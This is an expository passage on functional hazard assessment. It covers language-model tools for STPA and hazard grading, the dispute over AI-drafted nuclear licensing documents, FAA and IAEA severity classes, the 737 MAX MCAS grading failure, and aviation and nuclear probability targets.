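Much of this work is repetitive, which makes it attractive to automate. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) described a free tool that uses language models to complete parts of an STPA. They reported high accuracy when they tested it on real analyses by engineers and researchers.

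The list of unsafe control actions must be complete as well as accurate. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) points out that missing a single one can leave a critical risk unaddressed. Its method uses a language model to extract the components from a document, combines each component with every possible unsafe action, and then removes false entries with up to four independent queries. Combining them mechanically is a sensible way to avoid gaps, but it cannot add a component that the document never mentions. The paper also notes that no structured collection of finished STPA results exists, which makes it hard to measure how much a model misses.

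The most detailed test so far is *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which collects 3,000 cases from industrial hazard analyses of cars. Every case involves the same malfunction, unrequested drive force, in different traffic and weather. Certified engineers wrote the original analyses. Two more reviewed each case and agreed about 90% of the time, and a senior engineer settled the disagreements.

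Nine language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, received 1,000 of the cases. For each case, they had to describe the hazard and the people at risk, then grade the risk under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard. Engineers using this standard judge how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily people could avoid the harm, then use a fixed table to combine the three judgements into an overall grade. The lowest grade requires only ordinary quality management. Above it are four safety grades, rising from A to D.

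The descriptions were plausible but incomplete. Most models scored above 0.9 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but none scored above 0.2 for matching the experts' account of how the event unfolds and in what circumstances. In one case, the experts described a car on a downhill road with another vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model's description put the car on a straight road and left out the distance.

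The models were weak at grading. Wu and colleagues scored them with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare grades as much weight as common ones. They also wrote a simple program with a few fixed rules, such as giving the highest severity to any case with a pedestrian or cyclist. They ran each model with two kinds of prompt and compared the 18 resulting combinations with the program.

| Judgement | Simple rules | Best language model | Combinations that the rules beat |
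|---|---|---|---|
| How often the situation arises | 0.113 | 0.318 | 0 of 18 |
| Severity | 0.444 | 0.514 | 12 of 18 |
| How easily people can avoid harm | 0.145 | 0.216 | 13 of 18 |
| Overall grade | 0.171 | 0.261 | 5 of 18 |

Some errors were overcautious. For a pedestrian 33 metres ahead of a slowing car, the experts chose grade B because the driver had room to react, but the model chose the stricter grade D. Underrating a hazard is more dangerous. When the experts graded a case A to C, the models placed it below all the safety grades 14.9% of the time. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first raised this to 41.0%.

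SAFARI covers one malfunction, so the results may not carry over to aircraft or reactors. It also gives the model the failure and the traffic situation at the start, so it does not test whether a model can discover a failure that nobody has listed. Discovery is the harder part of FHA and the part where a new source of ideas would help most. Wu and colleagues conclude that current models suit hazard exploration and documentation better than unsupervised risk assessment. Their results are more direct evidence against unsupervised risk assessment than for using models in exploration and documentation.

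Model-written engineering documents can also look better than they are. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) compared documents from three language models with those of human experts, and an automatic measure rated the texts as closely similar. When the researchers read the best set by hand, they found premature requirements, unsupported estimates, and overspecification. Each of these could do harm in an FHA. For example, a reader can't tell from the number alone whether a failure rate is unsupported or based on 20 years of records.

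Tying each entry to evidence is a partial remedy. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) links generated scenarios to reports in the Aviation Safety Reporting System, where pilots and others describe incidents, so a reviewer can check the source. But incident reports cover only events that have already happened and that someone chose to report, so they help less with a new design.

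Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory for reactor research, has tried language models on hazard analysis and licensing documents. In *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to carry out STPA, first on an automatic emergency brake for cars and then on one channel of the protection system in the APR1400, a South Korean reactor design. For the reactor, they supplied reference documents and a dictionary to help the model read the control diagram. They also tried a model on assessing whether a plant's protections are diverse enough to survive a common fault. They present these analyses as public demonstrations based on limited design information, so the work shows that engineers can run STPA with a language model but doesn't show that the resulting list of hazards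 is complete.

### The licence draft and the dispute over paperwork

In March 2026 the US Department of Energy (2026) announced that Gordian, an AI tool from the company Everstar, had produced a 208-page licensing document in one day, a task that normally takes a team four to six weeks. INL, Argonne National Laboratory and Microsoft also took part. *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes the result as a proof of concept for chapter 5 of a licence application.

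Gordian converted an existing preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor from the Department of Energy's format into sections equivalent to an NRC application, and flagged missing information. It did not analyse the reactor from scratch. An expert then checked the output for accuracy, gaps, consistency and writing, and the Department reports that it showed "quality, rigor, and depth". The one day covers only generating the document, not the expert's check. The team was still developing a scoring system for Gordian's output when the Department made the announcement, so the evidence of quality is one expert's favourable opinion of one document.

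Heidy Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra had already objected to such projects in the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025). Both support nuclear energy, according to the AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*. They argue that companies offering faster paperwork misunderstand its purpose. Engineers write a safety analysis so that "those responsible for the risks should understand and control them". If a model writes the analysis, the company may have the document without understanding the risks.

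They also doubt that human review will catch the mistakes. A model can produce convincing text that contains a subtle error in a dose limit or omits a hazard, and people tend to trust automated output. Careful checking might take longer than writing the document. They cite a 2025 review by NASA's Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman, who found no study of how automation affects the people who supervise the production of safety arguments.

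Some of this evidence is weak or out of date. The AI Now Institute report compares the scores of GPT-4o and Claude on factual tests, which were below 50%, with the 95–99% reliability expected of nuclear systems. The scores are for older models answering trivia-style questions, while the reliability range is for equipment, so the comparison has little bearing on licensing. The report also cites an experiment in which AI made experienced programmers 19% slower, but they used tools from early 2025 and were not safety engineers.

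The argument about understanding applies even to a perfect draft, because its owners could still be unable to explain why the plant is safe or to notice when a later change makes it unsafe. The argument is strongest when a model identifies and grades the hazards. It is weaker for the Gordian test, because people could have gained the necessary understanding when they prepared the original safety analysis.

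Supporters reply that experts remain in charge. The Department of Energy summarises its approach as "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". Jackson Harter, an INL scientist who uses AI to draft regulatory and safety documents, told Cowboy State Daily (*Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?*, 2026) that it gets him "between 70 and 90% of the way there", that the expert is ultimately responsible, and that the time saved leaves more for developing and testing safety measures. Harter was not responding to Khlaaf and Guerra, but his point about time is the best available reply to them. Engineers who spend less time formatting may well understand their plant better. The reply fails if they also hand the reasoning over to AI, or if managers use the time saved to shorten the schedule.

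Nicholas Buggs of the NRC told a symposium that the agency's experts are "always validating" what AI tools produce, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*. To test how well this checking works, researchers could plant known errors in model-written analyses and compare how many the reviewers find with how many go undetected when engineers write the analyses themselves.

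Some researchers also want to automate the exchange between company and regulator. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) demonstrates an automated cycle of NRC questions and company answers for one subsystem of an advanced reactor. If software wrote both the application and the regulator's questions, both could have the same gaps.

The NRC's capacity to check is also under strain. In October 2026 it finalised a rule that lets companies reuse safety analyses from Energy and Defense Department reactor projects, which could make conversions like Gordian's more common. The agency insists its reviews will remain independent. But FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* also reports that the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 full-time staff, and that Commissioner Bradley Crowell warned that the people the agency has already lost were its "very senior, most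 experienced folks".

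## Grading the severity of each failure

Once analysts have listed the failure conditions, they grade each one by its effects. The FAA describes this step as necessarily qualitative, so engineers and pilots judge the severity, backed by tests or a simulator where needed. Grading a failure condition too low can leave the finished aircraft as unsafe as missing a hazard would.

### The five aviation classes

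The FAA's circular on large aeroplanes defines each severity class by how a failure affects the aircraft, the pilots, and everyone else on board or nearby.

| Class | Aircraft | Passengers, cabin crew and others | Pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | No effect on capability or safety | Inconvenience | No effect on workload |
| Minor | Slight reduction in capability or safety margins | Physical discomfort | Slight increase in workload |
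| Major | Significant reduction in capability or safety margins | Physical distress, possibly injuries | Discomfort, or a significant increase in workload |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in capability or safety margins | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | Distress or workload so great that nobody can rely on them to do their tasks accurately or completely |
| Catastrophic | Normally the loss of the aircraft | Multiple deaths | Death or incapacitation |

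The worst effect in any column determines the class, so a failure that leaves the aircraft undamaged can be hazardous if it overwhelms the pilots. "Multiple" means two or more, so a failure that kills two passengers is catastrophic, while one that kills a single passenger may be hazardous. The FAA also treats any failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing as catastrophic, unless its other guidance specifies a different class. For some hazardous failures, the manufacturer must show that the aircraft and crew can cope well enough to prevent a catastrophic outcome.

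"Slight", "significant" and "large" have no numerical definitions, and most disagreements about grades are over these words. The grade does not depend on whether the rules require the equipment. An airliner must carry a transponder, which identifies it to air traffic control, but losing it may be only a minor failure. The failure of an automatic flight system can be catastrophic, even though no rule requires one.

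These tests explain most of the grades for losing all ability to slow down. An unexpected overrun at high speed can kill many people, so it is graded catastrophic. An overrun that the crew has prepared for will probably be slower and cause fewer serious injuries, so it is hazardous. A low-speed collision while taxiing may injure people but is unlikely to kill them, so it is major.

The UK Ministry of Defence grades a loss of brakes as having no safety effect when the crew is taxiing and knows about the failure. That looks too low by the FAA's tests, because steering a large aircraft around obstacles without brakes adds to the pilots' workload, which makes the failure at least minor.

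Analysts may not assume favorable conditions when they grade a failure. For example, an aircraft's flight manual states the runway length the aircraft needs to land. The FAA tells analysts to assume the runway is only that long, so they cannot lower the grade for brake failure on the grounds that most runways are longer.

### Counting on the crew

Manufacturers may take credit for the crew's response, which means that they grade a failure by its effects after the pilots have acted. The FAA first expects them to verify three things:

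- the aircraft gives the warning in all the relevant phases of flight, whatever caused the failure;
- the crew will recognise the warning;
- the crew can reasonably be expected to take the right action in time.

The crew's action must not require exceptional skill or strength, or interfere with other safety tasks. Manufacturers should consult pilots and specialists in human performance, and in complex situations they may need to confirm the result in a simulator or in flight. They must also consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all. The FAA adds that manufacturers should not use crew action in place of good design.

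If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, analysts may assume that the crew will respond correctly. The FAA allows this because it does not consider numerical estimates of crew error feasible. Analysts therefore treat the crew as either always responding correctly or never doing so, which can hide a large risk. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, and is major if the crew responds correctly but destroys the aircraft if they do not. That rate is acceptable for a major failure. But if one crew in 100 responds wrongly, the failure destroys an aircraft once in 10 million hours (1/100,000 × 1/100), a hundred times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure.

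The FAA also tells analysts to grade the loss of a warning as major unless the manufacturer can justify another class. If a failure without warning would be catastrophic, the combination of that failure and the loss of its warning must be extremely improbable. Analysts must also assess false alarms, since pilots who see many of them may stop reacting. A warning must come early enough for the crew to prevent the catastrophe.

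### Minor failures that are catastrophic together

Analysts often grade a failure on the assumption that something else still works. The FAA lists a similar function on another, unaffected system as a reason to lower a grade. It also warns that failures graded minor or major on their own can be hazardous or catastrophic together.

An airliner slows down with its wheel brakes, its ground spoilers and its thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Losing the reversers alone might be minor, because the brakes can stop the aircraft without them, while losing only the spoilers might be major. But if all three need the same signal that the aircraft has landed, the loss of that signal can disable them all. At Warsaw in 1993, the landing-gear signals that kept the spoilers shut also delayed the thrust reversers.

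Such a combination is easy to miss when separate teams assess the brakes, spoilers and engines, because each team can grade its own system correctly without any of them listing the dangerous combination on a worksheet.

### How reactor designers grade functions

Nuclear designers start from the safety function and ask what would happen if it failed when needed. The IAEA's *Safety Classification of Structures, Systems and Components in Nuclear Power Plants*, a 2014 guide known as SSG-30, has them put each function in one of three categories. They then use the category to assign the equipment to a safety class.

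The category depends on how bad the consequences would be, how often the plant is likely to need the function, and how soon it needs it after something goes wrong. The guide has three levels of consequence:

- **High:** the plant releases more radioactive material than the regulator accepts for a design basis accident, or a key physical value, such as fuel temperature, exceeds the limit for one. A design basis accident is one that designers must plan for and show that the plant can control.
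- **Medium:** the release or physical value exceeds the stricter limit for an anticipated operational occurrence, a disturbance that designers expect at least once in the plant's life.
- **Low:** workers receive radiation doses above the authorised limit.

SSG-30 accounts for time by distinguishing two plant states. In a controlled state, the chain reaction has stopped, cooling is adequate and releases are limited. The plant must reach this state quickly, often through automatic action. It then moves to a safe state, which operators can maintain for a long time.

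| Purpose of the function | High consequence | Medium consequence | Low consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a controlled state after an anticipated operational occurrence | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 |
| Reach a controlled state after a design basis accident | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 |
| Reach and maintain a safe state | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 3 |
| Limit the consequences of accidents beyond the design basis | Category 2 or 3 | Not categorised | Not categorised |

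In the bottom row, category 2 is for functions that back up a category 1 function and control the accident before the core melts. Functions that deal with the core after it has melted belong in category 3.

The IAEA assigns functions for the worst accidents to the lowest category, reasoning that such accidents are much rarer and the equipment may therefore need less stringent design rules. This is sensible only if the estimate of their frequency is sound. At Fukushima, the plant's owner had not prepared for the flood that disabled the normal safety systems and created a need for equipment of this kind. SSG-30 draws on experience up to 2010, and the IAEA left the lessons of Fukushima for a later revision.

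Reactor trip belongs in category 1 because the plant needs it to reach a controlled state and the consequence of its failure is high. If the trip does not act when the cooling pumps stop, the fuel can exceed the limits for a design basis accident. A control system that makes trips less frequent by keeping temperatures steady belongs in category 3.

Equipment normally has the safety class, from 1 to 3, that matches the category of its function. Equipment that serves several functions takes the highest class that any of them requires. Designers may move equipment down a class if the plant would not need it for some time after the event, but they must show that it will be reliable enough, for example because technicians would have time to repair it. Some parts protect the plant without performing any action. Designers grade these directly by the consequence of failure, so the shell of the reactor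 vessel is in class 1.

### Reactor trip in the UK EPR

The EPR is a large pressurised water reactor. AREVA and EDF's *PCSR* (2012), the pre-construction safety report for the British version, uses categories A to C instead of 1 to 3. It puts the rapid insertion of neutron-absorbing material ("negative reactivity") in category A because the plant needs it to reach a controlled state.

Under the report's rules, the principal equipment for a category A function belongs in class 1, and a second system that performs the same function by different means belongs in class 2. The EPR needs such a second system for frequent faults. Supplying water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, is in category B because the report counts it as long-term cooling after the plant has reached a controlled state.

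Under the British nuclear regulator's principles, which AREVA and EDF quote, designers may not consider backup systems when they categorise a function. Shutting down the reactor is equally important whether the plant has one shutdown system or three. In aviation, a working alternative can lower a failure's severity grade, so a later change to the alternative can make the grade wrong even if the original system stays the same.

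SSG-30 assumes that a function fails by not responding, which suits protection systems because they are idle most of the time. The assumption is less useful for a system that might act when it should not. The EPR report partly fills this gap with criteria from IEC 61226, an international standard for nuclear instruments and controls. Under these criteria, a function belongs in category A if its unwanted action would have unacceptable consequences that no other category A function prevents.

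### Cars, military equipment and the INES scale

An aviation severity grade already includes the pilots' expected response. The car industry's ISO 26262 rates severity, exposure and controllability separately, which makes its assumptions about the driver easier to see. The worst controllability rating means that fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid harm, and the best of the three main ratings means that at least 99% could.

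The overall grade is D only if all three ratings are the worst possible, and each step down in any rating lowers the grade by one level. A failure that is likely to kill and that most drivers cannot control therefore falls from D to A if the dangerous situation is very rare. An aviation analyst would normally keep the severity at catastrophic and account for the rarity in the probability calculation.

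US military standard 882E, issued in 2012, has four severity categories: catastrophic, critical, marginal and negligible. They cover environmental damage and financial loss as well as injury. One death or a loss of $10 million is enough for the catastrophic category. An accident that kills one passenger could be catastrophic under this standard but only hazardous under the FAA's. Analysts combine severity with probability to find the level of risk, which determines how senior an official must accept it.

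Authorities use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) after an event to tell the public how serious it was. The scale runs from 0, for events with no safety significance, to 7, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl and Fukushima are at level 7, and Three Mile Island is at level 5.

Unlike an INES rating, which is based largely on actual events, a design grade depends on what could happen. When the automatic trip failed at Salem in 1983, operators shut the reactor down and nobody was hurt. Automatic trip still belongs in the highest design category, because the next failure might happen when operators have less time.

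### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher. They tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle like its predecessor, so it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). In manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS responded to a high angle of attack by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

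Boeing's functional hazard assessment graded unintended MCAS activation as major in normal flight and hazardous in an extreme banked manoeuvre. Both grades depended on Boeing's assumption that the pilots would notice the nose dropping and the trim wheel turning beside them, pull back on the control column, and move the stabiliser back with their thumb switches. It also assumed that if the problem continued, they would cut power to the stabiliser's motor, a procedure that 737 pilots learned by heart.

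A committee of the US House of Representatives later published Boeing documents that gave a typical pilot reaction time of about four seconds and described the failure as catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten. The severity grade therefore depended on whether the pilot took about six seconds longer than usual to react.

Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The test did not reproduce the other effects of a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, such as false stall warnings and conflicting airspeed readings, so the pilots in the simulator had an easier problem to diagnose than those in the accidents.

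MCAS also became more powerful during development. At first it operated only at high speed, required both a high g-force and a high angle of attack, and could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where the g-force condition no longer applied, and raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees. If the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS could act again five seconds after the pilots stopped correcting it. Boeing kept the major grade because it reasoned that repeated actions would be no worse than one, since the pilots would correct each in turn.

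The Boeing 737 MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. Under the FAA's fail-safe principle, a single failure may have a major result but not a catastrophic one. Boeing had graded unwanted MCAS action as major, so it was allowed to rely on one sensor. The principle would have ruled out this design if the grade had been catastrophic.

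On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the instruments showed conflicting airspeeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots repeatedly brought it back up but eventually lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew had faced the same fault, switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely.

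Boeing and the FAA responded by reminding pilots of the procedure while Boeing worked on new software. The FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal accidents over its life if nothing changed, but let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 shortly after take-off. The crew switched off the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They apparently switched the motor back on, MCAS acted again, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

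A hazard assessment has to cover the range of pilots who will actually fly the aircraft, and two of the three crews known to have faced this fault did not recover. Some pilots and investigators partly blame the crews for not following the procedure sooner or controlling their speed better. Even if they are right, that does not justify the grade.

### Why the grade was wrong, and why nobody corrected it

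The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States but does not regulate aviation, took part in both foreign investigations. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) sets out concerns about how Boeing and the FAA had assessed the aircraft. The pilots had not responded as Boeing's hazard assessments assumed, and FAA guidance had let manufacturers make such assumptions without clear direction on how several simultaneous alerts might affect a crew.

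According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), the NTSB wanted the FAA to require better alerts, procedures or training wherever pilots might not act as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB also called for similar reassessments of most other passenger aircraft and for reliable ways to check assumptions about pilots during certification.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that Boeing's certification documents had not presented MCAS to the FAA as a complete, integrated function. Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard assessment as the design changed, and had not adequately reviewed or tested the assessment's assumptions.

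The NTSB's findings help to explain why the original grade was too low, and the Review's help to explain why it stayed the same after MCAS's authority quadrupled. Better simulator tests at the start would not have been enough if nobody repeated them after the redesign.

### What changed in the aircraft, the law and the guidance

Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree substantially. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it now moves the stabiliser only as far as the pilots can counteract with the control column. These changes make the outcome depend much less on how fast the pilots react. The FAA allowed the aircraft to return to service in November 2020.

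In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now give the FAA information about safety-critical systems, including those that manoeuvre an aircraft without input from the pilot. Section 115 told the FAA to impose new requirements on manufacturers that modify an existing type. They must:

- assess how failures in each significant design change would affect the whole aircraft, using realistic pilot response times;
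- update the assessment after later significant changes;
- give FAA staff the data and assumptions behind it.

Each requirement corresponds to something that went wrong with MCAS.

The FAA revised its guidance in 2024 partly to follow section 115. The circular now tells manufacturers to consider how complicated the crew's task is, what training they have had, and whether the number of failure conditions might affect their performance. It also warns against relying too much on crew action. A manufacturer that followed it would have to show that pilots could recognise unwanted MCAS action among the other alarms.

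The guidance still has a weakness, because analysts may treat the crew's response as certain once it passes the FAA's checks. If one crew in ten would respond incorrectly, a simulator test of ten crews would still have about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of showing no errors. Such a small test can expose a bad assumption, but it cannot show that crews almost never make mistakes.

### Signs of an under-graded failure

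A reviewer cannot regrade every row of a large worksheet. Some entries deserve a closer look:

- **The grade depends heavily on the crew.** The reviewer can ask what the class would be if the crew did nothing, or acted ten seconds later than expected.
- **The tests were too easy.** Crews in the simulator should face all the alarms that the fault would cause, and should not know in advance which fault to expect.
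- **The function has changed since analysts graded it.** More authority, a wider speed range or a new trigger all call for a new assessment.
- **The worksheet covers only one unwanted action.** If the system can repeat the action, the crew may tire or lose control even though they could handle it once.
- **The grade relies on a backup that shares something with the failed system.** A common sensor, power supply or piece of software can disable both.
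- **A higher grade would force a redesign.** This gives a manufacturer a strong incentive to keep the lower one, especially late in a project.
- **Designers have moved reactor equipment down a class because the plant would not need it immediately.** They should show that technicians could reach and repair it during the accident, when the area might be flooded or radioactive.

The reviewer can remove the most favourable assumption from any of these entries and grade the failure again. If the new grade is catastrophic, the manufacturer needs strong evidence for that assumption or a design that does not depend on it.

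## Setting the targets

The severity class that engineers assign to a failure condition determines how often the condition may occur. The FAA states the limit for each class in words and in numbers.

| Severity class | Permitted likelihood | Meaning | Limit per flight hour, on the order of |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Any | No requirement | None |
| Minor | Probable | May happen one or more times in the life of each aircraft | 1 in 1,000 |
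| Major | Remote | Unlikely to happen to any one aircraft, but may happen several times across many of them | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Extremely remote | May happen a few times in the life of all aircraft of the type | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Extremely improbable | Not expected in the life of all aircraft of the type | 1 in a billion |

Each limit is 100 times stricter than the one before, going from minor to catastrophic. Manufacturers do not have to calculate anything for minor failures, because ordinary industry practice already keeps them within the limit. The limits for the higher classes are worded "on the order of", so the FAA may accept a calculated rate of twice the limit for a major failure and three times the limit for a hazardous or catastrophic one.

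The numerical limits match the verbal definitions well for a small fleet. If 500 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, a hazardous failure at its maximum allowed rate would happen three times on average, and a catastrophic one at its own limit would have a 3% chance of happening. With 5,000 aircraft, the chance of the catastrophic failure rises to 26%, which is high for an event described as "not expected".

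### Where one in a billion comes from

The FAA traces the catastrophic limit to the British regulators who certified Concorde. They reached it in four steps:

1. Severe accidents from all causes happened about once in a million flight hours.
2. By a rough estimate, hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused 10% of them. The regulators concluded that systems should cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours.
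3. For Concorde, this limit applied to all catastrophic failure conditions added together. Analysing every one to prove the total was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100.
4. They divided the allowance equally, which gave each condition one in a billion per flight hour (1/10,000,000 ÷ 100).

The accident rate in the first step is out of date because flying has become much safer since the 1960s. If severe accidents now happened once in 10 million hours, the same steps would give a limit of one in 10 billion. The FAA has kept the old limit because it considers the safety of aircraft in service acceptable. That is a reasonable defence, but it means the limit no longer depends on the original calculation.

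The 10% share of accidents attributed to systems depends on how investigators assign causes. The two 737 MAX crashes, for example, could count as system accidents or partly as crew accidents. The share also changes when other causes become rarer. If systems cause one accident in ten and better training halves the number of other accidents, systems then cause 18% of accidents, although they are no less safe than before.

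The assumption of 100 conditions matters most for a complex aircraft, because the limit for each condition stays the same however many there are. An aircraft with 500 catastrophic failure conditions, all at the limit, would have one such failure every 2 million hours on average, which is five times the rate originally allowed for systems. In practice many conditions are far below the limit, so the real total may be much lower.

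The count also depends on how analysts divide the failures. A condition that occurs five times in a billion hours fails the test, but it could pass if analysts split it into five narrower conditions that each occur once in a billion hours. A reviewer can guard against this by adding up the rates of all the catastrophic conditions and comparing the total with one in 10 million hours, as the Concorde standard originally required.

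Even an aircraft with exactly 100 catastrophic failure conditions could have a poor safety record. If each condition were at the probability limit, a fleet that flew 300 million hours would have 30 catastrophic failures. The FAA warns that its figures are not accident-rate goals or expectations, and it relies on other requirements to keep the real rate much lower.

### No single failure may be catastrophic

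The most important of these requirements, which is not numerical, is that a catastrophic failure condition must not result from a single failure. US rules impose this in addition to requiring that such a condition be extremely improbable. Even a part with a calculated failure rate of one in a trillion hours therefore cannot be the only thing that prevents a crash.

No single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, because nobody can confirm that a part fails only once in a billion hours. Testing 1,000 copies for a combined billion hours would take about 114 years. When a catastrophe requires two independent failures, engineers can work with failure rates they can measure.

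In one FAA example, one of the two failures can stay hidden. If the chance that the hidden failure is already present is one in 1,000, the other failure can occur as often as once in a million hours, because the product is one in a billion. If the other failure occurs once in 100,000 hours, the manufacturer must reduce the chance of the hidden failure to one in 10,000. The FAA accepts this arrangement only if the manufacturer first shows that adding a monitor or another backup would be impractical.

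The rule has some exceptions:

- **Failures that would not happen.** Manufacturers may exclude a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it simply would not occur. They may not use a probability calculation to make this judgement.
- **Very rare conditions.** Manufacturers need not assume that a single failure coincides with weather or another outside condition that is itself extremely remote.
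- **Some protective equipment.** A cargo fire system may have no backup, because its failure matters only if there is also a fire. Any single failure that disables it must still meet the standard for major failures.
- **Failures under separate rules.** Debris from a burst engine rotor can destroy an aircraft, and the FAA deals with it through rules on engines and their installation.

The rule also depends on correct grading, as the single sensor behind MCAS showed.

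### Why the number alone is not enough

The FAA intends its figures only for causes that engineers can control statistically, such as parts that wear out at a known rate. A calculation that leaves out systematic faults can still produce an impressive result.

Experience takes precedence over calculation. Suppose a manufacturer calculates that a total loss of electrical power will occur once in a billion hours, but a similar system on an earlier aircraft has already lost all power twice. The FAA would not accept the calculation as proof that the failure is extremely improbable, because the manufacturer has evidently missed something.

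Manufacturers must also justify their assumptions and data. If they cannot validate an assumption that matters to the result, they should add a safety margin or show that the conclusion would hold without that assumption. According to the FAA, meeting the numerical targets provides some, "but not necessarily sufficient", evidence of compliance.

A manufacturer does not always need a numerical probability. For a simple, conventional installation with a good service record, experienced engineers may conclude from the design and its history that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable.

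### From public risk to limits on the reactor

Reactor regulators start with the risk to people who live near a plant. In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals on the principle that nuclear power should not add significantly to the other risks people face. It defined "significantly" as more than 0.1%, which produced two quantitative health objectives:

- **Prompt death.** For an average person within about a mile of the plant, the risk of being killed quickly by a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in any other accident. About one American in 2,000 died in an accident each year, so the limit is one in 2 million per year.
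- **Cancer.** For people within 10 miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. About one American in 500 died of cancer each year, so the limit is one in 500,000 per year.

These objectives are awkward for a designer to use, because whether a plant meets them depends on the weather, the local population and how quickly people evacuate. The NRC therefore uses two subsidiary targets for water-cooled reactors. Core damage frequency should be below one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the frequency of a large early release should be below one in 100,000.

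The subsidiary figures can be calculated from the objectives and an estimate of how deadly each kind of accident would be. Suppose a large early release would kill one in 20 of the people within a mile. A release frequency of one in 100,000 per year then gives each of them a risk of one in 2 million per year (1/100,000 × 1/20), which is exactly the limit. Similarly, if core damage would eventually cause fatal cancer in one in 50 of the people within 10 miles, a frequency of one in 10,000 per year gives each of them a risk of one in 500,000 per year. NRC studies of existing plants estimated lower death rates than these, which leaves some margin.

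In 1990, the NRC set a further goal for new designs, a large release frequency below one in a million per year. It also wanted the containment to hold in at least nine out of ten core damage accidents.

The health objectives count only deaths among people close to the plant, so they leave out most of the harm from Fukushima, such as the evacuation and the cost. By themselves, they would allow such accidents far more often than any government would. The limit on core damage also restricts accidents that ruin a region without killing many people, so it is more useful than its derivation suggests.

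### International and British targets

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the IAEA, published widely used targets in 1999. For existing plants, it recommended a core damage frequency below about one in 10,000 per reactor-year. It expected emergency measures at the plant to make large releases at least ten times rarer than core damage, or about one in 100,000 per reactor-year. For new plants, it tightened the core damage target to one in 100,000 and, instead of setting a frequency target for large early releases, asked designers to eliminate them in practice.

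Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets two figures for each risk in its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), a basic safety level and a stricter basic safety objective. A new plant should at least meet the basic safety level. Once a plant meets the objective, ONR's inspectors do not normally press for further improvement, but the owner must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

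| Accident risk, per year | Basic safety level | Basic safety objective |
|---|---|---|
| Death of any one person off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Dose of more than 1,000 mSv to someone off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Immediate or eventual death of 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The British safety level for individual death is the highest risk that ONR would normally tolerate in a new plant, whereas the US objective for prompt death is a goal. Comparing them directly is therefore misleading, although the safety level is 200 times the US objective. The British objective of one in a million lies between the two US figures.

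ONR's principles have no target for core damage, so they can also cover nuclear sites without a reactor. Unlike the US goals, their target for accidents that cause 100 or more deaths counts people far from the plant, whose individual risk is tiny.

### The Part 53 rule

Since April 2026, companies that want to build a reactor in the United States have had another option. Part 53 is a set of NRC rules for commercial nuclear plants of any design, and applicants can choose it instead of the older rules, which the NRC wrote mainly for water-cooled reactors. The text in eCFR's *Part 53* (2026), the government's online code of regulations, contains no figure for core damage or large release. Applicants must instead meet three requirements:

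- **A dose limit for design basis accidents.** A person at the edge of the plant's exclusion area must not receive more than 250 mSv in any two hours after the release begins. The same limit applies at the outer edge of the surrounding low-population zone while the whole radioactive cloud passes.
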